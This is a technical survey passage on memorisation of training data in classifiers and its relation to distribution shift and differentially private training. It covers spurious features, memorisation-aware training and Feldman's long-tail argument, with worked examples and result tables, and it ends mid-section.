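# Memorisation of Training Data and Sensitivity to Distribution Shift

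## Memorisation, distribution shift and differential privacy defined

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, such as the word "cow" to a photograph. A training algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to fit a set of labelled examples. The classifier memorises a training example when its correct answer on that example depends on having been trained on it. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one on which people test or use the model. It can occur when a hospital trains a tumour detector on its own tissue slides and then lends it to another hospital. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one training example can influence the trained model, and therefore limits memorisation. These ideas raise the questions of whether models that memorise more do worse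 under distribution shift and whether differentially private training makes models more robust to it.

Intuitively, the answer to both questions is yes. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, observe that machine-learning courses teach memorisation as the opposite of generalisation, which is good performance on data the model has not seen. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls memorisation "the most extreme case of overfitting". A model that has only stored its answers should fail when its inputs change.

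The evidence is mixed, even without distribution shift. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a penalty that suppresses memorisation during training. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images in a hundred classes, it lowered test accuracy even at weak settings. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) also gives a theoretical result against the intuition, proving for a simplified model of learning that a model which memorises all its training data can still do well on new combinations of rare features. The intuition is therefore a hypothesis, and testing it requires exact definitions.

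### Ordinary training and the train-test gap

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train, looks for the parameters w that make the average loss on the n training examples as small as possible:

minimise over w: (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label, f(xᵢ; w) the model's output, and ℓ a loss that grows as the model gives the right label less probability. Many versions, including the one in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024), add a small penalty for large parameters, known as weight decay. The formula includes only training data. Its use is justified by the assumption that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, and distribution shift is the failure of that assumption.

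Even without distribution shift, a model is usually more accurate on its training examples than on fresh ones, and this difference is the train-test gap. Overfitting, in the textbook sense, happens when fitting the training set more closely lowers accuracy on fresh data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, points out that modern networks typically reach 95 to 100% accuracy on their training sets, while their test accuracy is often between 50 and 80%. The same algorithms exceed 90% training accuracy on ImageNet when every label is replaced with a random one. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the network must have fitted each one individually.

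### The memorisation score

Feldman turned this into a number for each example. Let S be the training set, A the training algorithm, and h the model that a run of A produces. The memorisation score of example i is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[ h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains on S ] − Pr[ h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains on S without example i ]

The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Suppose someone trains a network 100 times with a certain photograph in the training set and 100 times without it. If the network labels the photograph correctly in 98 of the runs with it and 35 of the runs without it, the score is 0.98 − 0.35 = 0.63. An easy photograph, labelled correctly in 98 runs with it and 97 without it, scores only 0.01 because the network can learn to label it from the rest of the data. Feldman suggests 0.5 as a possible threshold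 for calling a label memorised, but the theory does not depend on that figure.

The average score over all the training examples, and over random draws of the dataset, is the expected gap between training and test accuracy, give or take the effect of one missing example. The first term averages to the expected training accuracy. The second averages to the accuracy on an example the model never saw, which is the expected test accuracy after training on n − 1 examples. If a procedure averages 99% on training data and 79% on test data, the mean score is about 0.20. A fifth of the examples could score 1 and the rest 0, or every example could score 0.2.

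Measuring memorisation directly, by removing one example at a time from a dataset of 50,000 and retraining, would take millions of training runs for a standard error below 0.1. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data. They used the same set of runs to score every example, comparing the runs that included it with those that did not. This took 4,000 runs for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. Strictly, the scores describe training on 70% of the data, not all of it. About 32% of ImageNet's examples scored 0.3 or more. The high-scoring examples were a mixture of atypical and mislabelled images.

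An example's score also depends on the other examples in the training set. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) ran a membership inference attack on models trained on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. Such an attack guesses from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training set. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it identified 1.5% of the training examples. The team then deleted the 5,000 most exposed examples and retrained. The attack identified 0.6% of the remaining 45,000, compared with the 0.1% expected if those examples had stayed as safe as before. Examples that had been ordinary became outliers once the more extreme outliers were gone.

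### What memorisation is not

Memorisation is distinct from overfitting, even though the average memorisation score equals the train-test gap. A large gap can occur alongside the best achievable test accuracy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes "benign overfitting", in which a network fits even the noise in its training data and still generalises well. In Becker and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, suppressing memorisation lowered test accuracy but left training accuracy unchanged. One explanation is that some memorised examples are rare, and their labels help with similar cases later.

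Becker and colleagues, however, measure something different from Feldman's score. They give each training image a random label and test whether one extra layer can predict that label from the network's internal representation, which is possible only if the representation retains something peculiar to the image. On CIFAR-100 the correlation between the two measures was 0.08. One reason they can disagree is that a low Feldman score means only that training on an example made little difference to the model's prediction of its label. If a training set contains two almost identical photographs of a cow, the model still answers correctly when either one is removed, so both score near zero even if the network has stored them both.

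Language models and image generators sometimes reproduce passages or pictures from their training data, including personal information. This verbatim recall is distinct from the memorisation score, which concerns only whether a classifier gets a label right. A classifier with a high score on a photograph may be unable to reproduce it. Recall in language models need not be strictly verbatim either. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work by Shilov and colleagues in which models assemble a memory from several partly overlapping sequences.

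Leakage is a fault in the test set in which some test examples also occur in the training set, so a model can score well on them through memorisation rather than generalisation. CIFAR-100 has this fault, and a cleaned version, ciFAIR-100, replaces the duplicated test images with new ones. Becker and colleagues found that suppressing memorisation harmed performance less on ciFAIR-100, and concluded that duplicates explain at least part of the loss on CIFAR-100. Leakage can also distort studies of distribution shift, because it inflates accuracy on the ordinary test set, from which any fall is measured.

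### Kinds of distribution shift

Photographs of cows and camels are a standard way to illustrate the types of shift. A training set might contain 1,000 of them: 450 of cows on grass, 50 of cows on sand, 450 of camels on sand and 50 of camels on grass. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses such a collection as a thought experiment, in which a network learns to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives a real example, in which a commercial recognition service identified a cow in an alpine pasture with 99% confidence but missed one on a beach.

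Write p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution, with x the picture and y the animal.

- **Covariate shift:** q(x) ≠ p(x) while q(y | x) = p(y | x). The pictures change in frequency or kind, but the right label for any given picture stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the case of a vision model that trains on daytime images and then works at night. A cow at night is still a cow.
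- **Label shift:** q(y) ≠ p(y) while q(x | y) = p(x | y). The test set might hold 800 cows and 200 camels, with nine cows in ten still on grass and nine camels in ten still on sand. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses the name "prior probability shift" for this.
- **Subpopulation shift:** the same groups occur in both datasets in different proportions. The four combinations of animal and background make up 45%, 5%, 45% and 5% of the training set; in the test set each might make up 25%.

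*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts that arise in practice, describes subpopulation shift as a change in the weights of a mixture. If P_g is the distribution of pictures within group g, the training distribution is Σ α_g P_g and the test distribution is Σ β_g P_g, with β different from α. The paper distinguishes this from tests on groups absent from training, such as cows on snow.

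These categories overlap. Moving from 45/5/45/5 to four equal groups is also a covariate shift, provided the animal is recognisable in every picture. Label shift is a subpopulation shift whose groups are the classes. None of these shifts changes what the labels mean. If zoologists decided that "camel" should include llamas, the correct answers would change, and robustness in the ordinary sense would not help.

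In the example, the animal's shape is a core feature because it predicts the label in every distribution under consideration. The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not after the shift. Bayat and colleagues add a third type, example-specific features, which are details of a single picture that have nothing to do with the label, such as a bent fence post. A network can use the post to recognise that photograph and recall its label.

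Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, show with Bayes' rule where the background enters a prediction. For core features c and background a,

P(y | x) = [ P(c | y) / P(c) ] × [ P(a | y, c) / P(a | c) ] × P(y)

In a photograph taken on grass where the animal is too blurred to identify, the core factor is 1, because the blurred shape favours neither animal. In the training data, 90% of cows and 50% of all animals stand on grass, so the background factor for "cow" is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. Half the animals are cows, so the probability of "cow" is 1 × 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. In a test set with balanced backgrounds, the background factor falls to 1 and the correct probability is 0.5. A model that still applies the old factor will assign 0.9, which is far too confident. When the animal is clearly visible, its shape is enough to identify it, so the model never needs to rely on the grass.

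### Three yardsticks

"Robust" can refer to several measurements. The shift gap is performance on data from the training distribution minus performance on shifted data. Performance after the shift is accuracy on the shifted data. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the group the model handles worst.

The table compares two invented models and a coin toss. Each model has one accuracy on matching pictures (cows on grass, camels on sand) and another on mismatched ones. Matching pictures make up 90% of the training distribution and 50% of the shifted data.

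| | Matching | Mismatched | Training distribution | After the shift | Shift gap | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 70% | 95.2% | 84% | 11.2 points | 70% |
| Model B | 80% | 76% | 79.6% | 78% | 1.6 points | 76% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 50% |

Model A gives the most correct answers after the shift, but Model B is better on its worst group. The coin has the smallest gap because its accuracy is at chance both before and after the shift. Any change to training that lowers accuracy everywhere will also shrink the gap if it lowers accuracy most on the training distribution. This matters for private training, which usually lowers accuracy.

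The absolute and relative increases in error can also move in opposite directions in real measurements. Beery and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. On full images, the error was 19.06% at camera sites that had supplied training data and 41.04% at new sites. After the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal, the errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. The gap narrowed from about 22 points to about 11, but the relative increase grew from 115% to 140%. Cropping was clearly an improvement, but the relative increase alone would suggest the opposite.

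Average accuracy can also hide poor accuracy on one group. Koh and colleagues describe a land-use classifier for satellite images with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds placed against land or water backgrounds, Bayat and colleagues list ERM at 97.3% average accuracy and 72.6% on the worst group. GroupDRO, a method that uses group labels to reduce the loss of the worst-off group, reached 90.2% on average and 86.5% on the worst group. Which is better depends on who will use the model and on which birds. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models on twelve datasets and found that worst-group accuracy trades off against other useful measures, including worst-case precision.

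### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a training algorithm, never of one finished model. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if they differ in one example. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours, in either order, and every set B of possible trained models,

Pr[ A(D) ∈ B ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ A(D′) ∈ B ] + δ

*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) uses the same inequality to define when an algorithm has removed the influence of chosen examples from a trained model. The number ε is the privacy budget, and smaller values are stricter. The two probabilities can differ by a factor of up to about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. The term δ is a small allowance for exceeding that factor, and practitioners usually set it below 1/n. With ε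 = 1, an outcome that has a 1% chance on one dataset has at most about a 2.7% chance on its neighbour, plus δ. The same limit applies to the chance that the model labels a given photograph correctly, so DP caps the memorisation score.

Papers differ on which datasets count as neighbours. Carlini and colleagues describe DP in terms of adding or removing one example, while other definitions replace one example with another. A replacement amounts to a removal followed by an addition, so a guarantee of ε under the add-or-remove convention gives only 2ε under replacement, and the same ε can stand for different degrees of protection. Feldman also uses a weaker variant in which the neighbours differ only in the label of one example. The guarantee also depends on whether it covers single examples or everything a person contributed. If one photographer contributed ten pictures, a guarantee of ε for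 each picture gives only 10ε for the photographer, because ε grows in proportion to the number of examples that change together.

The standard private training method, DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, modifies stochastic gradient descent. The ordinary algorithm draws a small random batch of examples, computes for each one the gradient (the direction in parameter space that raises its loss fastest), and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction to the average. DP-SGD alters each of these steps in two ways. It clips every example's gradient gᵢ to a maximum length C:

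ḡᵢ = gᵢ · min( 1, C / ‖gᵢ‖ )

Then it adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients before updating the parameters:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (η / L) · ( Σᵢ ḡᵢ + z ), with z drawn from N(0, σ²C²I)

Here η is the step size, L the expected number of examples in a batch, and σ the noise multiplier. N(0, σ²C²I) is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC in every coordinate. If C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and keeps its direction, while a gradient of length 0.4 is unchanged. Clipping ensures that adding or removing one example changes the sum of gradients by at most C. Otherwise, a single unusual photograph could change the sum by any amount, and no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it. Each update uses up some of the privacy budget. An accounting method combines σ, the chance that an example enters a batch, and the number of updates into a final ε for a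 chosen δ. More noise or fewer updates give a smaller ε.

Feldman notes that differentially private training leaves a remarkably small gap between training and test accuracy, but that accuracy on ordinary test data is well below the best available. He cites a comparison on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits, in which accuracy was 82.7% with privacy and 92.8% without it. The private method in that comparison was not DP-SGD.

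## How memorising exceptions lets a model keep a spurious feature

Suppose a network trains on the 1,000 photographs of cows and camels and learns to classify them by background. It labels the 900 matching pictures correctly and gets the 100 mismatched ones wrong. Those 100 errors still add to the training loss, so training continues. The network could start using the animal's shape, which would correct all 100 at once, or it could memorise them one by one from details such as the bent fence post. If it memorises them, it reaches perfect training accuracy but still classifies every new picture by background.

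The main argument that memorisation harms robustness comes from Bayat and colleagues. They argue that a spurious correlation does damage when the network can also memorise the exceptions, but need not ruin the network by itself. Perfect training accuracy then hides the network's reliance on the spurious feature. They mention networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays that relied on whether the patient was standing or lying down.

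### The setup and the order of learning

Bayat and colleagues reduce the problem to inputs with three parts:

x = ( x_y, γ·x_a, ε )

Here y is the label (+1 for a cow, −1 for a camel) and a is the background (+1 for grass, −1 for sand). The core feature x_y is a number close to y, and the spurious feature x_a is a number close to a. The last part, ε, is a list of d random numbers with standard deviation σ_ε, which represent the example-specific features. The background matches the label in 90% of the training data but only 50% of the test data, a subpopulation shift that makes the background useless for predicting the test labels.

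The factor γ, which is 5 in the simulation, makes the spurious feature larger and therefore faster to learn. If x_y and x_a equal y and a exactly, each of the 1,000 examples initially pushes the weights with strength 0.5, because the model starts by giving each label a probability of 0.5. All the examples push the core feature's weight in the same direction, for a total of 500. On the spurious feature's weight, 900 push one way and 100 the other, for a net push of 400, which the factor of 5 raises to 2,000. The spurious feature's weight therefore grows four times as fast as the core feature's. Since the spurious feature is also five times as large, its effect on the model's output grows twenty times as fast.

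The model soon classifies by background. The matching examples then have almost no error left, so the exceptions drive most of the further changes to the model. When Bayat and colleagues removed the example-specific features (ε), the model could correct the exceptions only through the core feature, so it came to rely on that feature and labelled new exceptions correctly too. With the example-specific features present, the model fitted each exception through that example's own random numbers. Training loss fell to zero, but the model still got new exceptions wrong. A version with two spurious features had the same result, with accuracy on the smallest group no better than guessing.

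### The theorem

Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the parts of the input. The model trains by ERM with weight decay of strength λ. The number of examples n goes to infinity, λ goes to zero more slowly than 1/√n, and the background matches the label in more than 50.1% of the training data. The model then reaches perfect training accuracy, and its behaviour on new examples depends on the example-specific features:

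- If σ_ε goes to zero, the model predicts y, the correct label, with probability approaching 1.
- If σ_ε stays above zero, d ≫ log n and γ ≫ σ_ε·√(d/m), where m is the number of matching examples, the model predicts a, the background, with probability approaching 1.

The condition on d makes the random parts of different examples almost perpendicular, so fitting one example barely affects the others. The condition on γ ensures that the model learns the spurious feature first.

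The proof also shows where the memorised part sits. After training, the weights are a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient αᵢ in proportion to the error remaining on that example. The output on training example i is then roughly

w_y·yᵢ + γ·w_a·aᵢ + αᵢ·σ_ε²·d

where w_y and w_a are the weights on the core and spurious features. The first two terms are the same for every picture of that animal on that background. The third comes from the overlap of the example's random part with itself, and a new picture lacks it. For a cow on sand, the first two terms can favour "camel" while the third tips the answer to "cow". Differential privacy limits this kind of influence from a single example.

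In the limit, every exception has a memorisation score of 1, because the model labels it correctly after training on it and otherwise predicts the wrong label from the background. Every example whose background matches its label scores 0, so with a 90% correlation the average score is 0.1. Accuracy is 100% on the training set, 90% on new data from the same distribution, and 50% after the shift, so the shift gap is 40 points and worst-group accuracy is zero. Without example-specific features, every score is 0 and accuracy is 100% before and after the shift.

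Zero training loss matters here because, apart from weight decay, only the loss moves the weights. The gradient is

(1/n)·Σᵢ (pᵢ − tᵢ)·xᵢ + λw

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to "cow", and tᵢ is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel. Each example pushes in proportion to its remaining error. An exception that the model has memorised has almost no error left, so it hardly pushes towards the core feature any more. The formula contains only training error, and that error is the same whether the model recognised a cow or a fence post.

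It is uncertain how far this carries over to real networks. The linear model is given its core feature, whereas a deep network has to build it from pixels. The proof also sets the core feature exactly equal to the label, which makes perfect accuracy after the shift possible. The condition d ≫ log n also looks too weak. By a standard result in learning theory, a linear classifier with far fewer weights than training examples has almost the same accuracy on its training set as on fresh data from the same distribution, so it could not score 100% on one and 90% on the other. The bad outcome therefore needs d to be at least comparable with n.

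The last step of the proof uses a theorem from *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), which explains the same behaviour differently. That paper also finds that ERM uses the spurious feature for the majority and overfits the rest, even when a perfect core feature is available. It attributes this to ERM's bias towards the max-margin classifier, which keeps the closest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary. In practice this favours small weights, and a feature five times as large needs only a fifth of the weight for the same effect. On this account, the max-margin bias causes the model to rely on the spurious feature, and memorising the exceptions is part of the resulting solution.

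### Sagawa and colleagues on larger models

The idea that memorising exceptions lets a model keep a spurious feature predates Bayat and colleagues' paper. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues studied overparameterised models, which have more than enough parameters to fit every training example. They gave rare groups extra weight in the loss so that each group counted equally, and varied the model's size. One task was to classify hair as blond or not in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Gender was the spurious feature, and blond men were the rarest group.

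The smallest CelebA network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% on test data. The largest networks had no training error and a lower average error, but their worst-group test error exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, and no model with zero training error did better than 42.4%.

Sagawa and colleagues argue that a model keeps a spurious feature when doing so leaves it fewer examples to memorise. Many models fit the training data perfectly, and training tends towards the one with the smallest weights. Memorising an example makes the weights larger, so training tends towards the model that has to memorise the fewest. In one of their simulations, with 3,000 examples, the spurious feature disagrees with the label in 10% of cases, so a model that uses it has to memorise 300. The core features are noisy, so even the best classifier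 that used only those would mislabel about 16% of the examples and have to memorise nearly 500. When the groups are the same size, a model that uses the spurious feature has to memorise 1,500, and in that case they found that larger models did better on the worst group. They also prove a version of the result for linear models. With at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority one, and enough random features to memorise with, worst-group error is at least two thirds. With no random features, it can be below a quarter.

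This complicates the claim that models which memorise more are less robust. In Sagawa and colleagues' account, the fragile model memorises less than a model built on the core features would, because the core features are noisy and leave more examples to fit individually. In Bayat and colleagues' setup, the core feature is exact, so the robust model memorises nothing. A model that memorises more overall can therefore be either more or less robust. In both accounts, though, the fragile model memorises mainly minority examples.

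Two further results show that memorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for the failure. Without the extra weight on rare groups, worst-group error was high at every model size. A small model trained by plain ERM can misclassify the exceptions instead of memorising them. Sagawa and colleagues also discarded majority examples until all groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of CelebA. On this subset a large network, with its capacity to memorise unchanged, reached a worst-group error of 15.1%, against 25.6% for the best small network with reweighting. Their average errors were almost the same.

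### Memorisation-aware training

Bayat and colleagues' remedy, memorisation-aware training (MAT), uses predictions on examples that a network has not seen. It works as follows:

1. Two networks each train on a random half of the data. This step comes from an earlier method, Cross-Risk Minimization (XRM), which also flips some of the labels to strengthen whatever bias each network picks up.
2. For every training picture, take the output of the network that did not train on it and convert it to probabilities. That network cannot have memorised the picture, so its answer reflects general features such as the background.
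3. Calibrate these probabilities against the true labels. If the pictures that the networks call "cow" are cows nine times in ten, full confidence in "cow" becomes 0.9.
4. Train a new network f. During training, add the logarithms of the calibrated probabilities p̄ to its outputs, so that the loss on example i becomes ℓ( softmax( f(xᵢ) + log p̄(·|xᵢ) ), yᵢ ).
5. Stop when worst-group accuracy on a validation set no longer improves, and use f alone to make predictions.

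In the example of the 1,000 photographs, suppose the two networks in step 1 go entirely by background. A cow on grass then gets p̄ = 0.9 for "cow", and a cow on sand gets 0.1. Before f has learned anything, the combined prediction already gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on matching pictures and 0.1 on exceptions, so each matching picture pushes the weights with strength 0.1 and each exception with strength 0.9. On the background feature, the 900 matching pictures push one way with a total strength of 90 and the 100 exceptions push the other way with the same total, so the net push is zero. All 1,000 pictures push towards the core feature, with a total strength of 180. The added term already supplies everything the background can predict, so f gains nothing by learning the background feature.

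But MAT does not penalise memorisation, so the new network could still fit the exceptions through their example-specific features. Bayat and colleagues argue that shifting the outputs is better than giving exceptions more weight in the loss. In a small logistic-regression experiment, reweighting changed the path of training, but training still ended at the max-margin classifier. Shifting changed both the path and the end point. In that experiment, however, the shift grows in proportion to the model's weights, whereas MAT fixes its shift before training starts. In a linear model whose weights keep growing, a fixed shift would eventually become negligible. Early stopping on worst-group accuracy may therefore account for part of MAT's success.

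### Accuracy on four datasets

Bayat and colleagues tested MAT on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The task in MultiNLI is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words are the spurious feature. The task in CivilComments is to determine whether an online comment is toxic. Each cell in the table gives average accuracy and then worst-group accuracy, in per cent. GroupDRO used group labels for training and validation, while ERM and MAT used them only for validation.

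| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 72.6 | 90.2 / 86.5 | 90.4 / 88.1 |
| CelebA | 95.6 / 47.2 | 93.1 / 88.3 | 92.4 / 90.5 |
| MultiNLI | 82.4 / 67.9 | 80.6 / 73.4 | 79.4 / 74.6 |
| CivilComments | 83.1 / 69.5 | 84.2 / 73.8 | 84.3 / 74.0 |

MAT raised worst-group accuracy over ERM on every dataset, by 43.3 points on CelebA and by 4.5 on CivilComments. Its lead over GroupDRO is small: 1.2 points on MultiNLI, where GroupDRO's results had a standard deviation of 4.8 between runs. Still, matching GroupDRO without the group labels that GroupDRO needs for training is an achievement. Average accuracy fell by 6.9 points on Waterbirds and by about 3 on CelebA and MultiNLI, but rose slightly on CivilComments.

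*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for regression that relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on the training distribution, so some loss of that performance is to be expected when a model stops relying on one.

Without group labels, even for validation, MAT kept most of its advantage on the first three datasets. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy fell to 68.1%, less than one percentage point above ERM's.

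### Whether less memorisation explains the gains

Bayat and colleagues also estimated the self-influence of each Waterbirds training example, which is how much the example raises the probability of its own label. This measure is close to the memorisation score. They computed it with TRAK, an approximation that avoids retraining. Under ERM, minority examples such as waterbirds on land had higher scores than majority ones. MAT lowered the scores overall and made them similar across groups. GroupDRO lowered them somewhat, mainly for waterbirds on land.

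This fits the argument but does little to test it. The average memorisation score equals the gap between training and test accuracy, so any method that raises minority accuracy on unseen pictures while fitting the training set equally well must lower the minority's average score, whatever the reason it works.

MAT also gives the exceptions more influence on training, nine times as much per picture in the example above, and this alone could explain its gains. Bayat and colleagues' results suggest that most of the benefit comes from finding the minority examples and giving them more weight. For comparison, they used XRM's held-out mistakes only to guess the groups, then trained with GroupDRO on those guesses. This gave worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds, 89.1% on CelebA and 72.1% on MultiNLI, compared with 88.1%, 89.9% and 73.0% for MAT without group labels. On CivilComments, XRM with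 GroupDRO scored four points higher than MAT.

Two papers from 2026 use memorisation to detect minority examples. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* looks for examples that a trained network has fitted individually, treats them as the minority, and rebalances training. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true group labels were available.

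Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, select a small training set instead. They approximate the memorisation score with an example's average loss over training, which takes less compute. They calculate this loss for two networks. They steer the first towards the spurious feature, and train the second with the first network's log-probabilities added to its outputs, much as in MAT. Their method first picks examples on which the first network had a high average loss, then fills any remaining places from the other examples using the second network's scores. An ordinary ERM network trained on the selected 10% of Waterbirds reached 91.9% accuracy on the worst group, up from 81.2% with the full dataset. Average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

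A random 10% of Waterbirds with equal groups did slightly better on the worst group, at 92.7%. On a dataset of coloured digits, the selection method scored 83.4%, compared with 71.7% for equal groups, whose results varied widely. Fazla and Hashemi did not report how much the final network memorised, so their experiment shows that the score helps to choose data, but not whether memorisation caused the original failure.

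A better test would remove memorisation from a trained network and change nothing else. *FairDropout* (Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2025) comes closest. It divided one layer of a CelebA network into neurons used by every example and neurons used by only some. Each training picture had its own fixed set of the second kind, so that the network could store details specific to that picture there. With those neurons on at test time, worst-group accuracy levelled off at about 45%, the same as ordinary ERM, but switching them off in the same trained network raised it to about 80%.

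This is the strongest evidence that memorisation does harm in a real network, since the training data and the loss were the same in both measurements. It is not conclusive, because the neurons set aside for memorising made up 80% of the layer, so switching them off removed much more than memorisation. Nanfack and Belilovsky also acknowledge that they did not establish how little the shared neurons memorise. The method improved worst-group accuracy on all five datasets of a wider benchmark, but the gains ranged from 2 points on chest X-rays to 20 on Waterbirds. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy varied between 56% and 72% depending on the settings, while plain ERM scored 69% in that benchmark.

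*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for neurons that store the minority examples of Waterbirds. Disabling up to three of them changed training accuracy by as much as 12 points on minority groups and at most about 2 on majority groups, while minority test accuracy stayed fairly stable. This is what one would expect of neurons that memorise. Worst-group accuracy rose by 9 to 24 points after networks were fine-tuned to depend less on such neurons. But this fine-tuning also puts more emphasis on hard examples, the same confounding factor as in MAT.

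Their starting network raises a different problem for the argument. It correctly labelled only 48% of landbirds on water and 70% of waterbirds on land in its own training set, and 36% and 57% on test data. Memorisation can account for the drop of 12 or 13 points between training and test, but the network had never fitted a large share of the exceptions in its training set. Its errors on them still contributed to the loss, and it relied on the background anyway.

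In the extreme case, a network trained on shuffled labels can only memorise. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* compares such a network with a normal one by measuring how differently each processes the classes internally. On ImageNet, the separation between classes was 0.365 for the normal network and 0.012 for the shuffled-label network, close to the 0.008 of an untrained network. On ImageNet-R, which contains stylised versions of ImageNet's classes, the normal network's separation fell by more than four fifths, to 0.064, but was still far greater than the shuffled-label network's, which fell by about half, to 0.006. These figures measure internal structure, not accuracy, and shuffled labels leave no core or spurious feature to choose between, so the experiment is not evidence for or against Bayat and colleagues' mechanism.

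### Core features that a network learns but does not use

Bayat and colleagues write that memorisation leaves "no incentive to learn robust, generalizable patterns". This is probably too strong for deep networks. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that, on images combining a core and a spurious object, some ERM networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, but a simple classifier could recover the core feature from their internal representations. On Waterbirds, networks trained on the usual data had learned the birds' features almost as well as networks whose training data had no spurious correlation. Retraining only the last layer, which turns the features into an answer, greatly improved worst-group accuracy.

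So the network can learn the core feature and then give it too little weight. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about GroupDRO, whose advantage over ERM came largely from better weighting in the last layer rather than better features. The linear theorem cannot distinguish between failing to learn a feature and giving it too little weight, because a linear model learns only weights. The theorem may describe the last layer of a deep network quite well but explain little about the layers below, especially in networks that had already learned useful features from ImageNet before they were trained on Waterbirds.

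*Freeze then Train* (2022) finds that ERM learns the core feature this well only when that feature is a much less noisy predictor of the label than the spurious one. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that, on medical data, last-layer retraining can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

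## When memorising rare examples improves predictions on new data

In the cow and camel example, memorising the exceptions did not help with new photographs, because no new photograph contains the same bent fence post. Suppose instead that the exception is the training set's only photograph of a white camel. Memorising its label may help the network recognise other white camels that it might otherwise get wrong. Feldman argues that real datasets contain so many such examples that a model has to memorise them to come close to the best possible accuracy.

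### Feldman's long-tail argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Each class is a mixture of many subtypes. Photographs of birds, for instance, differ in species, viewpoint and surroundings. A few subtypes are common, but the many rare ones together make up a sizeable share of the data.
2. A learning algorithm cannot reliably label a subtype until it has seen an example of it.
3. In a training set of n examples, many subtypes appear exactly once. A single example does not reveal whether its subtype makes up about 1/n of all data, so that more examples will probably turn up, or about 1/n², so that they almost certainly will not. Feldman calls the more frequent subtypes "atypical" and the less frequent ones "outliers".
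4. Fitting one example of a subtype changes the model's predictions on the rest of that subtype. Feldman calls this coupling.

An algorithm that does not fit these single examples, or singletons, avoids some useless memorisation but loses accuracy on the atypical subtypes.

One of Feldman's examples shows the size of the effect with a training set of n = 1,000 photographs and two labels. Half of all photographs come from 500 atypical subtypes, each with a frequency of one in 1,000. The other half come from 500,000 outlier subtypes, each with a frequency of one in a million. The label of one subtype gives no information about another's, so an algorithm can only guess the label of a subtype it has not seen. On average, the training set contains 684 singletons, 184 from atypical subtypes and 500 from outlier subtypes. The remaining 316 photographs come from atypical subtypes that appear more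 than once.

| | Fits every example | Guesses on singletons |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy on new photographs | 65.8% | 56.6% |
| Train-test gap | 34.2 points | 9.2 points |

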